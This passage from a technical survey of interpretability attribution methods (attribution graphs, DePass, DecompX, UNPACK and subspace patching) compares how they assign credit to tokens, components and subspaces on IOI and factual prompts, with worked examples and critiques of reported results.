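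To explain the model's behaviour on a particular prompt, they hold this replacement model's attention weights and normalisation divisors at their values from the original run, and add an error term wherever the transcoder's output differs from the MLP's. The corrected model then reproduces the original activations and logits exactly. Its features have linear effects on the inputs to other features' activation functions.

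The attribution graph has nodes for the prompt's tokens, the active features, the errors and the possible outputs. The edge from a source $s$ to a target $t$ has the value

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

where $a_s$ is the source's activation and $w_{s \to t}$ is the total weight of the linear paths between them. The edges into a feature sum to its input before the activation function. Suppose a feature receives 0.9 from earlier features, 0.3 from tokens and 0.3 from errors. Its input is 1.5, and the graph leaves a fifth of it unexplained.

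In one example, the prompt contained "The National Digital Analytics Group" and the first letter of its acronym, "N", and the model completed the acronym with "DAG". The graph had paths from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" to features for saying their first letters, and then to a feature for saying "DAG". Graphs for even short prompts can have millions of edges, so Ameisen and colleagues remove the less influential parts. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and reduces the explained behaviour by 20%.

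An error depends on the prompt, but error nodes have no incoming edges, so a token that acts through an error gets no credit for that effect. *CLT-Forge* (2026) reports that transcoders on GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B explained 70% to 80% of the variance in the activations they reconstruct. The graphs had a replacement score of about 0.8, which measures how much of the influence from start to output runs through features instead of errors. Their completeness score, which measures how much of the input to each node the graph explains, was 0.95. *Cross-Layer TopK* (Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that 27% of the variance remained unexplained on the larger Qwen3-8B. The unexplained share was highest in the middle layers. In layers 15 to 19, it was more than 40% when every layer had the same number of active features, and letting the number vary reduced it by less than two percentage points.

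The errors can also matter for the model's behaviour. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) reports that in graphs built from SAE features, removing the errors in the residual stream severely disrupts the model. The named features therefore don't fully account for the model's behaviour, which also depends on errors that nobody has interpreted.

The error terms guarantee a perfect match on the original prompt, so the match is not evidence that the features work as the model does. Ameisen and colleagues tested this by changing features and comparing the effects with the graph's predictions. The effects were generally in the predicted direction, with some exceptions. Grant and colleagues note that some experiments of this kind multiply feature values by as much as 15, which could push the model into states it never normally reaches.

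Holding the attention weights fixed also means that the graph shows what information a head moved, but not why the head attended where it did. In the acronym example, "National" had little influence, and Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it acted mainly by steering attention. Similarly, a graph of an IOI prompt could show the Name Movers copying "Mary" to the final position, but not the position signal that directs their attention to "Mary".

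## Can one calculation answer at all three levels?

Integrated gradients scores tokens, path patching tests connections between components, and distributed alignment search finds subspaces. Hong and colleagues designed DePass ("decomposed forward pass") to score tokens, components and subspaces with one procedure. DePass splits the model's internal vectors into parts, carries each part through the remaining layers, and measures how much each part adds to the answer's logit. It uses the model's own weights and activations, so unlike an attribution graph, it needs no trained replacement for the MLP blocks.

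### A forward pass in parts

DePass begins with an ordinary run of the model and stores every attention weight, neuron activation and normalisation divisor. It then goes through the calculation again with these values fixed:

1. At a chosen layer, write the residual stream at each position as a sum of parts. Part 3, for example, might stand for whatever came from the third token.
2. At each normalisation step, divide every part by the stored divisor for the whole vector.
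3. In each attention head, use the stored weights to carry every part from earlier positions to later ones, and add the result to the same part there.
4. In each MLP block, divide every neuron's output among the parts.
5. After the last layer, take the dot product of each part with the answer's unembedding vector. This is the part's score.

With the stored values fixed, normalisation, attention and the unembedding are all linear, so DePass can apply them to one part at a time. The MLP block needs a rule, because a neuron responds to its total input. DePass first measures how strongly each part $x_m$ excites the neuron, using the neuron's input weights $k$ (its "key"). It then turns these excitations $e_m$ into shares $s_m$ with a softmax:

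$$e_m = k \cdot x_m, \qquad s_m = \frac{\exp(e_m)}{\sum_{m'} \exp(e_{m'})}$$

Part $m$ receives $s_m\, n\, w$, where $s_m$ is the part's share, $n$ is the neuron's stored activation, and $w$ is the neuron's output vector (its "value"). The shares are always positive and add up to 1, so the parts still sum to the original state after every layer, and the final scores sum to the logit.

Like an attribution graph, DePass holds the attention weights fixed, so it can't explain why a head attended where it did. In the IOI circuit, it therefore gives the S-Inhibition heads no credit for influencing where the Name Movers attend. Hong and colleagues acknowledge this limit. Splitting both the query and the key into one part per token would produce a term for every pair of parts, so a prompt with 100 tokens would need 10,000 terms for each attention score. UNPACK, the method of Chen and colleagues,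 does assign credit through queries and keys, but it works backwards from a single output.

### Three starting splits

For token scores, the split starts at the embeddings. At each position, one part contains that token's whole embedding and the other parts are zero. As the attention heads move information forward, the parts at the last position become nonzero, and the 14-token IOI prompt ends with 14 vectors there, one for each token.

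For component scores, the split starts at the layer that contains the components. Each head's output is one part, and the residual stream that entered the layer is another, so a layer with 32 heads has 33 parts. Splitting an MLP block by neuron works the same way and gives 11,009 parts in Llama-2-7b. The scores from one layer's split add up to the logit, but scores from different layers overlap. If a head in layer 5 writes a vector that a head in layer 10 passes on, both heads get credit for it in their own layers' splits.

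For subspace scores, DePass projects the state at a chosen layer onto the subspace and treats the projection and the remainder as two parts.

The calculation depends on the choice of output token only in its last step, so one pass can explain every possible next token. Hong and colleagues give scores for the prompt "The capital of France is" with two continuations, "Paris" and "known". Subtracting one set of scores from the other gives the scores for the difference between the two logits.

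| Token | Score for "Paris" | Score for "known" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start marker | −0.30 | 0.09 | −0.39 |
| The | 1.20 | 1.91 | −0.71 |
| capital | 8.94 | 6.00 | 2.94 |
| of | 1.02 | 1.41 | −0.39 |
| France | 5.06 | 1.80 | 3.26 |
| is | 1.20 | 1.41 | −0.21 |
| Total | 17.12 | 12.62 | 4.50 |

"Capital" has the highest score for both continuations, but "France" does slightly more than "capital" to favour "Paris" over "known". The average attention weights, which don't depend on the continuation, give "capital" and "France" equal importance.

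DePass can also stop at an earlier layer and measure how much each token contributes to a direction there, such as one from a probe or an SAE. In one example, a Llama-3.1-8B SAE feature labeled "climate change and its associated impacts" had an activation of 7.5 on the word "environmental". DePass attributed 9.4 to the word "climate", 21 tokens earlier, and −0.7 to "environmental". The feature therefore seems to have responded to the topic of the sentence rather than to the word at that position. Hong and colleagues present this as a case study and did not check it by deleting "climate".

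### DecompX and earlier decompositions

DePass belongs to a line of work that began with the weaknesses of attention weights. In 2020, Kobayashi and colleagues multiplied each attention weight by the vector it weights and used the length of the result as a score. Two later methods, GlobEnc and ALTI, also accounted for the residual stream and normalisation. But both lost information about direction by reducing each vector to one number per layer, then combined the layers with attention rollout. Suppose two tokens contribute (3, 0) and (0, 3) to a state, and the next layer uses only the first coordinate. The vectors have the same length, so rollout would give both tokens equal credit, although only the first has any effect.

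Modarressi, Fayyaz and colleagues (2023), in *DecompX*, kept the vectors and passed them through every layer with the attention weights fixed, as DePass does. At each neuron, DecompX replaces the activation function with a straight line from zero to the neuron's actual operating point. Each part then receives a share in proportion to its excitation:

$$s_m = \frac{e_m}{\sum_{m'} e_{m'}}$$

A Transformer also adds constants, called biases, which don't come from any token. DecompX divides these among the tokens too, giving more to tokens whose vectors are long and point along the same line as the bias. Without this step the scores would not add up to the output.

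Modarressi and colleagues tested DecompX on text classifiers built on BERT and RoBERTa. They replaced the highest-scoring tokens with a mask token, which these models had seen throughout training. On film-review sentences, accuracy averaged over all amounts of masking was 40.8% when DecompX chose the tokens, compared with 57.7% for ALTI and 64.5% for integrated gradients, where lower is better. When they instead kept only the top 10% of tokens, accuracy fell from 92.9% by 2.6 percentage points with DecompX, 7.3 with the best other vector method and 15.6 with the best gradient method.

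DecompX was also tested with one element removed at a time. Removing the MLP blocks hurt the results significantly. Removing the final classification layers hurt them even more, because the scores then measure how much of a token reached the last layer but not which label it supported. Removing the biases made little difference to the ranking.

DecompX scores only input tokens, and Modarressi and colleagues did not have the resources to test it on text generators such as GPT-2. Hong and colleagues extended the idea to text generators and to any starting split, and replaced the proportional rule with the softmax.

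### One state, three splits

A network with only two numbers per vector is enough to compare the splits and the rules. In this example, which ignores normalisation, the state at the last position after an attention block is (0.6, 1.4). Split by token, the state is the sum of (0.6, 0) from token A and (0, 1.4) from token B. Split by component, it is the sum of (0.6, 0.4), which a head has just written, and (0, 1), which came through the residual stream. Split by subspace, it is the sum of (1, 1), its projection onto the direction (1, 1), and a remainder of (−0.4, 0.4).

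Next comes one ReLU neuron, whose activation equals its total input if that is positive and zero otherwise. Its input weights are (1, 1), so its activation is 2. Its output vector is (1, 0), so it adds (2, 0) to the state. The final state is (2.6, 1.4), and the logit is the first coordinate, 2.6.

To score token A with DePass, we start with the 0.6 it already has in the first coordinate. Token A excites the neuron by 0.6 and token B by 1.4, so the softmax gives A 31% of the neuron's output, or 0.62. A's score is therefore 1.22. Token B starts with nothing in the first coordinate, so its score is the remaining 69% of the output, or 1.38. The table repeats the calculation for the other splits and adds the proportional rule.

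| Part | Vector | Excitation | Softmax score | Proportional score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token A | (0.6, 0) | 0.6 | 1.22 | 1.20 |
| Token B | (0, 1.4) | 1.4 | 1.38 | 1.40 |
| Head | (0.6, 0.4) | 1.0 | 1.60 | 1.60 |
| Residual | (0, 1) | 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Subspace along (1, 1) | (1, 1) | 2.0 | 2.76 | 3.00 |
| Its complement | (−0.4, 0.4) | 0 | −0.16 | −0.40 |

Each pair adds up to 2.6 under both rules, so we can't use additivity to decide which scores are right. The rules differ most for the subspace. The complement does not excite the neuron at all, yet the softmax gives it 12% of the neuron's output, because the exponential of zero is 1. This changes the complement's score from −0.40 to −0.16.

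Removing a part and recalculating the logit gives an independent check on the proportional scores. Without the complement, the state is (1, 1) and the logit rises to 3.0, so the complement's causal effect is −0.4, as the proportional rule predicts. In this network, the proportional scores match the effects of removal for all six parts. They would not match if removing a part pushed the neuron's input below zero. With excitations of 3 and −1, the proportional rule gives the first part a score of 3, but removing that part lowers the activation by only 2, from 2 to 0.

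### What the softmax changes

Under the proportional rule, a single vector produces all six scores in the example. The logit depends on the state directly through (1, 0) and via the neuron through (1, 1), so its total dependence is (2, 1). Each part's score is its dot product with (2, 1). For example, (0.6, 0) gives 1.2 and (−0.4, 0.4) gives −0.4. The same holds in a full Transformer once the attention weights, divisors and neuron slopes are fixed, because the calculation is then linear. We can find the vector by working backwards from the logit. Apart from the treatment of biases, DecompX must therefore give the same token scores as CP-LRP, the version of relevance propagation that treats attention weights as constants.

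The scores for tokens, components and subspaces are then consistent with each other, because adding two parts always adds their scores. This no longer holds with the softmax, because a part's share depends on how we divide the rest of the state. In an example from Hong and colleagues, the model splits "Catalonia" into two tokens, which score 6.16 and 1.27 in the prompt "Catalonia belongs to the continent of", a total of 7.43. The word scores 6.38 when DePass treats it as one unit from the start. In another of their prompts, the three pieces of "Darrieux" total 6.05, but the whole name scores only 4.12. The sum over the whole text barely changes in either prompt, so the difference has gone to other words.

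The scores also depend on the number of parts. If one part excites a neuron by 2 and the only other part has no effect on it, the softmax gives the active part 88% of the output. With 99 inactive parts, its share falls to 7%. When each of the 11,008 neurons in a layer is a separate part, the residual stream would need to excite a later neuron by 9.3 to receive half of that neuron's output, even if no other part excited it. The inactive parts all receive the same small share, so the ranking can stay the same, but the sizes of the scores become hard to interpret.

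Because the softmax uses an exponential, its shares are never negative, so a part that lowers a neuron's activation still gets a positive share of its output. With excitations of 3 and −1 and an activation of 2, the proportional rule assigns 3 and −1, while the softmax assigns 1.96 and 0.04. The exponential also makes the shares depend on the scale of the weights. In the example with token A, doubling the neuron's input weights and halving its output vector leaves every output of the network unchanged but lowers the token's score from 1.22 to 0.94.

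One advantage of the softmax is that no part can receive more credit than the neuron wrote. Under the proportional rule, excitations of 10 and −8 would split an activation of 2 into credits of 10 and −8, and such large opposing credits could build up over many layers. Hong and colleagues compared the softmax with two linear rules before choosing it, but only by deleting tokens from factual prompts in Llama-2-7b. Deletion tests depend on the ranking of the scores, and the comparison did not cover subspaces, where the choice of rule mattered most in the example.

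### How Hong and colleagues tested each level

The experiments used different tasks and measures for the different kinds of unit. All the models were chat or instruction-tuned versions.

| What DePass scored | Tasks | Models include | How they judged the scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens, for the answer | Known_1000, IOI | Llama-2-13b, Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen2-1.5B | Change in the answer's probability after deleting tokens |
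| Heads and neurons, for the answer | IOI, CounterFact | Llama-2-7b, Llama-3.2-1B and 3B, Qwen2-1.5B and 7B | Accuracy after disabling components |
| Tokens, for an "untruthful" direction | CounterFact, TruthfulQA | Six models from 1.5 to 70 billion parameters | Accuracy after deleting tokens |
| Subspaces, for the next token | Translated factual prompts | Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2-7B | Decoded words and a plot |

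The token-level and component-level experiments both used IOI, and two of the smaller models were tested at both levels. Nobody applied the subspace split to IOI, although the position signal there would have been an obvious target. Three of the experiments used CounterFact, a collection of factual statements with false alternatives, but one used plain prompts, another used prompts containing a false statement, and the third used translated prompts. The results therefore show how DePass performs within each level, but we can't use them to rank the levels.

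### Deleting tokens

Hong and colleagues ran the deletion test on IOI prompts and on Known_1000 prompts, which the model must complete with a fact (for example, "Audible.com is owned by"). They compared DePass with three gradient methods, including integrated gradients, and three attention methods, including rollout. In Llama-2-13b, deleting DePass's top tokens changed the answer's probability substantially more than deleting the other methods' top tokens, on both tasks. When they kept only the top tokens, the methods performed about equally well, with the attention methods slightly ahead. They suggest that most methods find the few tokens needed to recover the answer, so this half of the test can't distinguish them.

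Jantsch and colleagues, who developed LTP, later included DePass in a comparison on Llama-3.1-8B. They replaced tokens' embeddings with zeros instead of deleting the tokens. As in their component tests, the total is the result for keeping the top units minus the result for removing them, so higher is better.

| Method | Facts (Known_1000) | Reading comprehension (SQuAD) | Film reviews (IMDb) |
|---|---|---|---|
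| LTP | 28.1 | 74.8 | 30.2 |
| Average attention | 19.2 | 72.4 | 11.5 |
| DePass | 16.3 | 59.2 | −15.8 |
| Integrated gradients | 14.6 | 61.6 | 11.1 |
| Random scores | 8.6 | 1.8 | 1.5 |

DePass did worse than average attention on all three tasks. On factual prompts, it did worse even in the test that removes the top tokens, where Hong and colleagues had found DePass clearly ahead. The two studies used different models and different ways of removing tokens, and either difference could explain the disagreement.

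The result on film reviews is harder to explain. Keeping DePass's top tokens preserved the answer less well than keeping random ones, scoring 69.7 against 85.9. Reviews are long, so the softmax spreads each neuron's output over many tokens, most of which did little to activate it. That could make the ranking close to random, but it doesn't explain why the ranking is worse than random. At a minimum, the good results on short prompts do not carry over to long ones.

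### Disabling heads and neurons

To test component-level attribution, Hong and colleagues took IOI and CounterFact prompts that the model had answered correctly, set the outputs of selected heads or neurons to zero, and measured accuracy. They removed the highest-scoring components in one test and the lowest-scoring in another. The comparison methods ranked components by the size of their output, by the size of their activation (for neurons), and by activation times gradient, which is attribution patching with zero as the replacement value. Hong and colleagues also ranked components by the absolute value of the DePass score, which puts those that strongly oppose the answer near the top.

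In Llama-2-7b, Hong and colleagues found that accuracy fell faster with DePass than with the other methods when they removed the top-ranked components, and stayed higher when they removed the bottom-ranked ones. They found similar results for heads and neurons in smaller Llama 3.2 models, and for heads in two Qwen2 models. They report these results as curves and claim a consistent advantage for DePass.

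This is better evidence for the ranking than for the scores. Accuracy changes only when the model switches to a different answer, so removing a head could eliminate much of the logit difference without changing accuracy. Zeroing a head's output can also disrupt the model beyond the loss of that head's contribution. And because scores from different layers overlap, the scores in a ranking across the whole network are not shares of a single total.

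DePass is much faster than removing neurons one by one (ablation). Scoring the 11,008 neurons of one middle layer in Llama-2-7b took 7.2 seconds instead of 321. It took 2.9 seconds instead of 235 in the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model, and 2.2 seconds instead of 135 in the 1-billion-parameter one. These are speed-ups of between 44 and 81 times, somewhat less than the "up to two orders of magnitude" that Hong and colleagues report. They did not time attribution patching, which needs less compute than ablation.

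DePass can in theory follow any number of parts in one pass, but each part needs its own vector at every position, so memory runs out and the experimenter has to process the parts in groups. Jantsch and colleagues object that the resources needed grow with the number of parts, which LTP avoids by working backwards. But LTP has to repeat its backward pass for each new output, whereas DePass can reuse its parts. DePass is therefore more convenient for explaining many outputs with a few units, and LTP for explaining one output with many.

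### Finding the tokens behind an "untruthful" direction

Hong and colleagues also used token scores to protect a model from false information. They preceded a question with a false statement, such as the claim that an actress whose mother tongue is Korean speaks French. They had trained a linear probe for each layer to distinguish truthful from untruthful prompts, and the probes in the middle and late layers were often more than 90% accurate.

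An earlier method, TACS, applies the probes to every token and deletes those whose internal vectors look untruthful. However, a token's vector also contains information from earlier tokens, so the flagged token may not be the source of the problem. In the example, the probe might respond most strongly at a full stop after "French". DePass traces the flagged vectors back to the input and deletes the tokens that contributed most to the untruthful direction. Both methods delete the same number of tokens from each prompt.

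The table shows accuracy on CounterFact, in percent.

| Model | No false statement | With false statement | After TACS | After DePass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b | 57.5 | 10.2 | 25.7 | 43.1 |
| Llama-2-13b | 60.7 | 4.9 | 13.1 | 34.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 60.6 | 3.3 | 16.0 | 59.2 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 72.2 | 9.5 | 33.3 | 55.6 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 44.0 | 3.5 | 17.8 | 43.3 |
| Qwen2-7B | 39.4 | 6.5 | 23.9 | 29.7 |

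DePass beat TACS in all six models, by 23 percentage points on average. In Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2-1.5B, it restored almost all the accuracy lost to the false statement. On TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, DePass beat TACS by only 2 to 5 points in the four Llama models and did worse in both Qwen models, by 8.2 and 3.6 points. Even after DePass had removed the suspect tokens, Llama-2-7b reached only 46.5% on TruthfulQA, below the 50% expected from guessing between the two options.

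Tracing a direction back to its source tokens clearly helped on CounterFact. But deleting the whole false statement would have restored the "no false statement" condition, so the experiment mainly tests how well each method finds that statement's words. Hong and colleagues did not compare DePass with another way of tracing the probe's output to tokens, such as integrated gradients. That comparison could show whether DePass's particular rules produced the gain.

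As with any probe, the result doesn't show that the model uses the direction to decide what is true, because deleting the false statement would improve the answers either way.

### Separating language from meaning

To test attribution to subspaces, Hong and colleagues examined whether a multilingual model stores the language of a text separately from its meaning. They translated factual prompts into several languages and trained a classifier to recognise the language from the model's internal vectors. They call the space spanned by the classifier's weights the language subspace, and everything perpendicular to it the semantic subspace. At layer 15 of Llama-3.1-8B, they split the internal vector into its parts in these two subspaces and used DePass to carry both parts to the last layer. They applied the unembedding to each part separately and listed the five tokens with the highest logits.

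In one prompt, the model had to give the native language of the Dutch mathematician Thomas Joannes Stieltjes. For the semantic part, "Dutch" came first in the English, French and German versions. The language part gave "a", "the" and "an" in English, "né" and "de" among others in French, and "nicht", "keine" and "eine" in German. In a two-dimensional plot, the language parts of different prompts also clustered by language.

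The common words in the matching language are the most informative result, because the classifier learned to recognise a language, not to produce its vocabulary. The clusters are weaker evidence, since the experimenters chose the subspace because it separates the languages. The "semantic" results are also less surprising than they look. The classifier has one weight vector per language, so the language subspace has only a few of the model's 4,096 dimensions. The semantic part contains all the rest, and removing a few random directions instead would probably also leave a remainder that favours "Dutch". Hong and colleagues did not report a comparison with random subspaces.

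The separation was less clean in Qwen2-7B when the prompt asked for the city where Charles Alfred Pillsbury died. The semantic part ranked "Minneapolis" first in French, German and Spanish, but its top five in English were "order", "aug", "which" and two versions of "Charles". The language part for English included "San" and "New", which often begin the names of American cities, and the one for German also included "San". Some information about the answer seems to have ended up in the language part.

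The softmax rule could contribute to this mixing. If the semantic part excites a later neuron by 1 and the language part doesn't excite it at all, the rule still assigns 27% of the neuron's output to the language part. When a neuron responds weakly to both parts, the rule splits its output almost equally between them, even though one part has thousands of dimensions and the other only a few. Repeating the test with the proportional rule would show how much of the overlap comes from the model and how much from the softmax rule.

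Unlike the experiments on tokens and components, this one did not measure faithfulness. The lists show which tokens each part favours, but not how much of the logit of "Dutch" each part supplied, which is the score DePass is designed to calculate. Hong and colleagues also did not change the language part to see whether the model would give the same answer in another language.

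## Do tokens, components and subspaces tell the same story about one task?

The three levels can be compared directly on the IOI task because researchers have scored tokens, heads and directions inside those heads in the same model, GPT-2 small. The known circuit implies a result at each level. At the token level, the second "John" should decide the answer, because nothing else in the sentence favours "Mary". At the component level, the S-Inhibition heads should affect the Name Movers by changing the Name Movers' queries. At the subspace level, the outputs of the S-Inhibition heads should contain separate directions for the position and the identity of the repeated name.

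DePass can't check the prediction about queries, because it holds the attention weights fixed. UNPACK, Chen and colleagues' method, also needs only one ordinary run, but it traces credit through queries and keys as well as values.

### How UNPACK traces credit

UNPACK treats attention heads and MLP blocks as the same kind of lookup. Each one calculates scores $S$, turns them into weights with a nonlinear function $\phi$, and adds up vectors $U_i$ with those weights:

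$$\text{output} = \sum_i \phi(S)_i\, U_i$$

In an attention head, $i$ indexes the positions the head can attend to, and $U_i$ is the vector it would copy from position $i$. In an MLP block, $i$ indexes the neurons, $\phi(S)_i$ is the activation of neuron $i$, and $U_i$ is its output vector.

The procedure starts with each component's direct contribution to the logit difference and works backwards:

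1. Divide a component's credit among its positions or neurons, according to how much each one added in the relevant direction. For the last step before the logits, this is the difference between the two names' unembedding vectors. Further back, it is the direction of the output that the attention or MLP block actually wrote.
2. Divide each neuron's credit among the earlier components that contributed to its input.
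3. Split each attended position's credit into thirds. The query third goes to components that wrote at the head's own position. The key and value thirds go to components that wrote at the attended position, according to how much they attracted the head's attention and how much of the copied content they supplied.
4. Repeat until all the credit reaches the token embeddings.

Each portion of credit can therefore be traced along a path of named components and branches. One path runs from the second "John" through the first MLP block at that position to the value branch of S-Inhibition head 8.6 (head 6 of layer 8, counting from 0). A token's score is the sum of the credit along all paths that start at it.

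The split into thirds is a convention, and LTP uses a different one. UNPACK also limits how far credit can grow when contributions nearly cancel. Suppose two components add 3 and −2 to a score of 1. Their proportional shares would be 300% and −200%. UNPACK instead divides by at least 80% of the total absolute size. The total here is 5, so the divisor is 4 and the shares are 75% and −50%. These sum to 25% rather than 100%, so the token scores need not add up to the logit difference. In a trial on 15 prompts, the token scores did little better than chance without the limit, and limits from 20% to 200% gave similar results.

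### Tests on ordinary text

Chen and colleagues first tested the links between components in five Pythia models with 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They measured how strongly each component affected the scores in later heads and, separately, in later MLP blocks. They subtracted the component's output from the inputs of those heads or blocks and recorded the rise in perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts text less well. Within layers, the rank correlation between the strength of the effect and the rise in perplexity averaged 0.72 to 0.86 for attention and 0.86 to 0.96 for MLP blocks.

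These correlations support the links but not the rules for dividing credit, because the strengths come from an earlier step that doesn't use those rules. Chen and colleagues also tested only about five components per layer and chose them to cover the range of strengths, which makes a high correlation easier to get.

Chen and colleagues tested the token scores separately on 300 sentences in GPT-2 small. They used the test from the AttnLRP study, which measures the area between two replacement curves, with zeros as the replacement value. UNPACK scored 0.085 and information flow routes 0.084, compared with 0.066 for AttnLRP, 0.049 for CP-LRP and −0.001 for random scores. The near tie shows a weakness of the test, because a method can do well on it while ignoring the target word, as information flow routes does.

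The result also depends on which number a method divides into attributions. GPT-2's raw logits are around −100, an arbitrary offset that doesn't affect the probabilities. When AttnLRP divided the raw logit, its ranking was better than the reverse ranking for only 6% of sentences. Subtracting the average logit over the vocabulary raised this to 99%.

### Recovering the circuit's connections

UNPACK can start from any component instead of the logits. To check the IOI circuit, Chen and colleagues started from the receiving heads on 100 prompts and ranked earlier heads by their credit in one branch. The table gives the median rank of the highest-ranked head in each group.

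| Connection | Branch | Group appears | Rank without layer 0 | Rank with layer 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S-Inhibition to Name Mover | Query | 100% | 1 | 3 |
| Duplicate Token to S-Inhibition | Value | 95% | 1 | 1 |
| Induction to S-Inhibition | Value | 96% | 2 | 5 |
| Previous Token to Induction | Key | 98% | 3 | 7 |

The "appears" column also excludes layer 0. In the Name Movers' key branch, the S-Inhibition heads appeared only 48% of the time, with a median rank of 10, so the choice of branch matters. UNPACK's results therefore match those of path patching on both which heads are connected and how. But Chen and colleagues already knew which heads and branches to examine, so this is weaker evidence that the method could discover an unknown circuit.

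### Copying and suppression at the second "John"

The second "John" gives the model another name to copy, which favours predicting "John", but the repetition also triggers the S-Inhibition heads, which suppress that prediction. A token score gives only the sum of these two effects.

Chen and colleagues estimated the suppression with control prompts that contain three different names, such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Paul gave an apple to". The credit "Paul" gets for predicting "Paul" shows copying without suppression. The credit it gets for predicting "John" shows what a name in that position gets without copying. The suppressed share of copying is then

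$$E = \frac{\text{(Paul for Paul)} - \text{(second John for John)}}{\text{(Paul for Paul)} - \text{(Paul for John)}}$$

All targets are logit differences with "Mary" as the alternative, and the credits in the table are percentages of the prompt's total positive credit.

| Method | "Paul" for "Paul" | Second "John" for "John" | "Paul" for "John" | $E$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UNPACK | 23.9 | 7.3 | 8.7 | 1.09 |
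| AttnLRP | 54.5 | 2.1 | −4.3 | 0.89 |
| CP-LRP | 73.9 | 26.2 | 2.5 | 0.67 |
| Information flow routes | 7.2 | 4.8 | 7.2 | undefined |

By UNPACK's scores, suppression slightly more than cancelled the copying. Replacing the second "John" with "Paul" makes "John" more likely relative to "Mary", because it removes the only clue that favours "Mary". The second "John" therefore has a negative causal effect on "John" relative to "Mary", but its token score for "John" is positive, at 7.3. A reader with only the token scores would conclude that it supported the wrong answer.

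The paths explain how a token with a positive score can also suppress its own name. Two of the strongest value-branch paths into S-Inhibition head 8.6 pass through Induction heads 5.5 and 6.9, which detect the repetition. A direct copying path would instead go through a head that attends to "John" and writes that name. However, Chen and colleagues inferred the amount of suppression from the controls and did not add up the copying and suppression paths separately.

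CP-LRP can't attribute the steering of the Name Movers to the second "John", but it still shows a reduction, probably because those heads already attend little to "John" in the actual run and copy less of it. Chen and colleagues caution that there is no known correct value of $E$, so a higher $E$ doesn't show that a method is better.

The sign of the token score also varies between models. The second "John" scored −39.6 in the 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model, +3.4 in the 2.8-billion one and −29.3 in the 6.9-billion one. The first "John" scored higher than the second in all five sizes, so the difference between their scores indicates suppression more reliably than either score alone.

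### Why layer 0 gets credit on every prompt

When Chen and colleagues included layer 0 in their rankings, many of the top-ranked heads were from that layer. The table shows the average share of the receiving heads' credit that went to some of the earlier heads, with all three branches combined.

| Earlier head | Receiving heads | IOI prompts | Three-name controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 (outside the circuit) | Name Movers | 13.3% | 13.6% |
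| 8.6 (S-Inhibition) | Name Movers | 1.5% | 0.6% |
| 3.0 (Duplicate Token) | S-Inhibition | 4.4% | 0.2% |
| 5.5 (Induction) | S-Inhibition | 3.0% | 0.3% |
| 0.1 (Duplicate Token) | S-Inhibition | 10.8% | 14.7% |
| 0.10 (Duplicate Token) | S-Inhibition | 12.1% | 9.1% |

On the IOI prompts alone, head 0.8 seems about nine times as important to the Name Movers as head 8.6. But head 0.8 gets the same credit in controls where no name repeats, while the credit of most circuit heads falls sharply. Chen and colleagues compare layer 0 to a bias term, a constant that a network adds on every input. A single run can't show whether a component would have contributed the same amount without the task.

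The comparison requires a control prompt that removes the task and leaves the rest intact, and some tasks don't have one. Chen and colleagues had no suitable control for the task of completing a range of years, so they couldn't show which credit was specific to it. In that task, four known groups of connections had median ranks between 2 and 3.5 without layer 0 and between 4 and 10 with it.

A component that gets high credit on every prompt can still be necessary. The first MLP block, in layer 0, is the only MLP block that GPT-2 small needed for the IOI task.

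The comparison can also miss task-specific components. Heads 0.1 and 0.10 belong to the circuit, but their credit hardly depends on whether a name repeats. A head can have equal influence on two prompts while passing on different information, such as that a name is repeated in one prompt and new in the other. Activation patching can detect this change because it replaces the content of the head's output, whereas a credit share measures only how much influence the head has.

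### Position and identity inside the S-Inhibition heads

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark of interpretability methods, tested whether the two signals in the S-Inhibition heads can be separated. They first refitted the formula for the logit difference on their own prompts:

$$0.048 + 2.005\, s_{\text{position}} + 0.768\, s_{\text{name}}$$

With each $s$ equal to 1 or −1 as before, the formula predicts a logit difference of 2.82 for the intact model, −1.19 after reversing only the position, and 1.29 after reversing only the name. Mueller and colleagues then patched whole heads or parts of heads and measured the mean squared error between the model's logit difference and the formula's prediction, where lower is better.

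| What the patch replaces | Error for position | Error for name |
|---|---|---|
| Whole heads | 2.45 | 2.82 |
| Selected coordinates of the heads' outputs | 2.22 | 2.35 |
| Selected principal components | 2.24 | 2.33 |
| Subspaces learned with DAS | 2.20 | 2.08 |

The whole-head results assign position to heads 7.3, 7.9 and 8.6, and the name to head 8.10. This division isn't clear-cut, because head 7.9 alone was just as good for the name, with an error of 2.80. For position, every head did badly on its own, with errors from 5.81 to 12.03. This supports Wu and colleagues' conclusion that the position signal spans several heads.

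Learned subspaces reduced the error by 10% for position and 26% for the name, as we would expect if individual heads carry both signals. But the errors remain large. The patched model's output typically differed from the prediction by 1.44 (the square root of 2.08), almost as much as reversing the name should change it (1.54). Some of this error may come from differences between prompts, which a formula with two inputs can't represent.

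Squared error has an advantage over effect size because it penalizes patches that overshoot the prediction. For example, the residual-stream direction that Makelov and colleagues learned had an effect of 140.7%, compared with 123.6% for the whole stream. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, prove that the effects of perpendicular parts add up to the effect of the whole, as long as a linear approximation holds. Under that approximation, the rest of the stream would have had an effect of −17.1%, partly cancelling the effect of the learned direction. In Tanyel and Ayvaz's experiments, most of this kind of excess disappeared when they trained DAS to match a target effect instead of rewarding larger ones. A subspace that moves the answer further than the whole vector does is therefore not necessarily a purer representation of the signal.

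### Dividing heads and MLP blocks into singular directions

Ahmad, Joshi and Modi (2025), in *Beyond Components*, derived directions from GPT-2 small's weights, without the causal model that DAS requires. They used singular value decomposition. This writes any matrix as a sum of simple terms:

$$W = \sum_k \sigma_k\, u_k v_k^\top$$

Term $k$ measures how far the input extends along $u_k$, multiplies the result by $\sigma_k$, and writes that amount of $v_k$. The $u_k$ are perpendicular to one another, as are the $v_k$. Ahmad and colleagues decomposed the matrices that determine where a head attends, the matrices that determine what it writes, and the input and output matrices of the MLP blocks.

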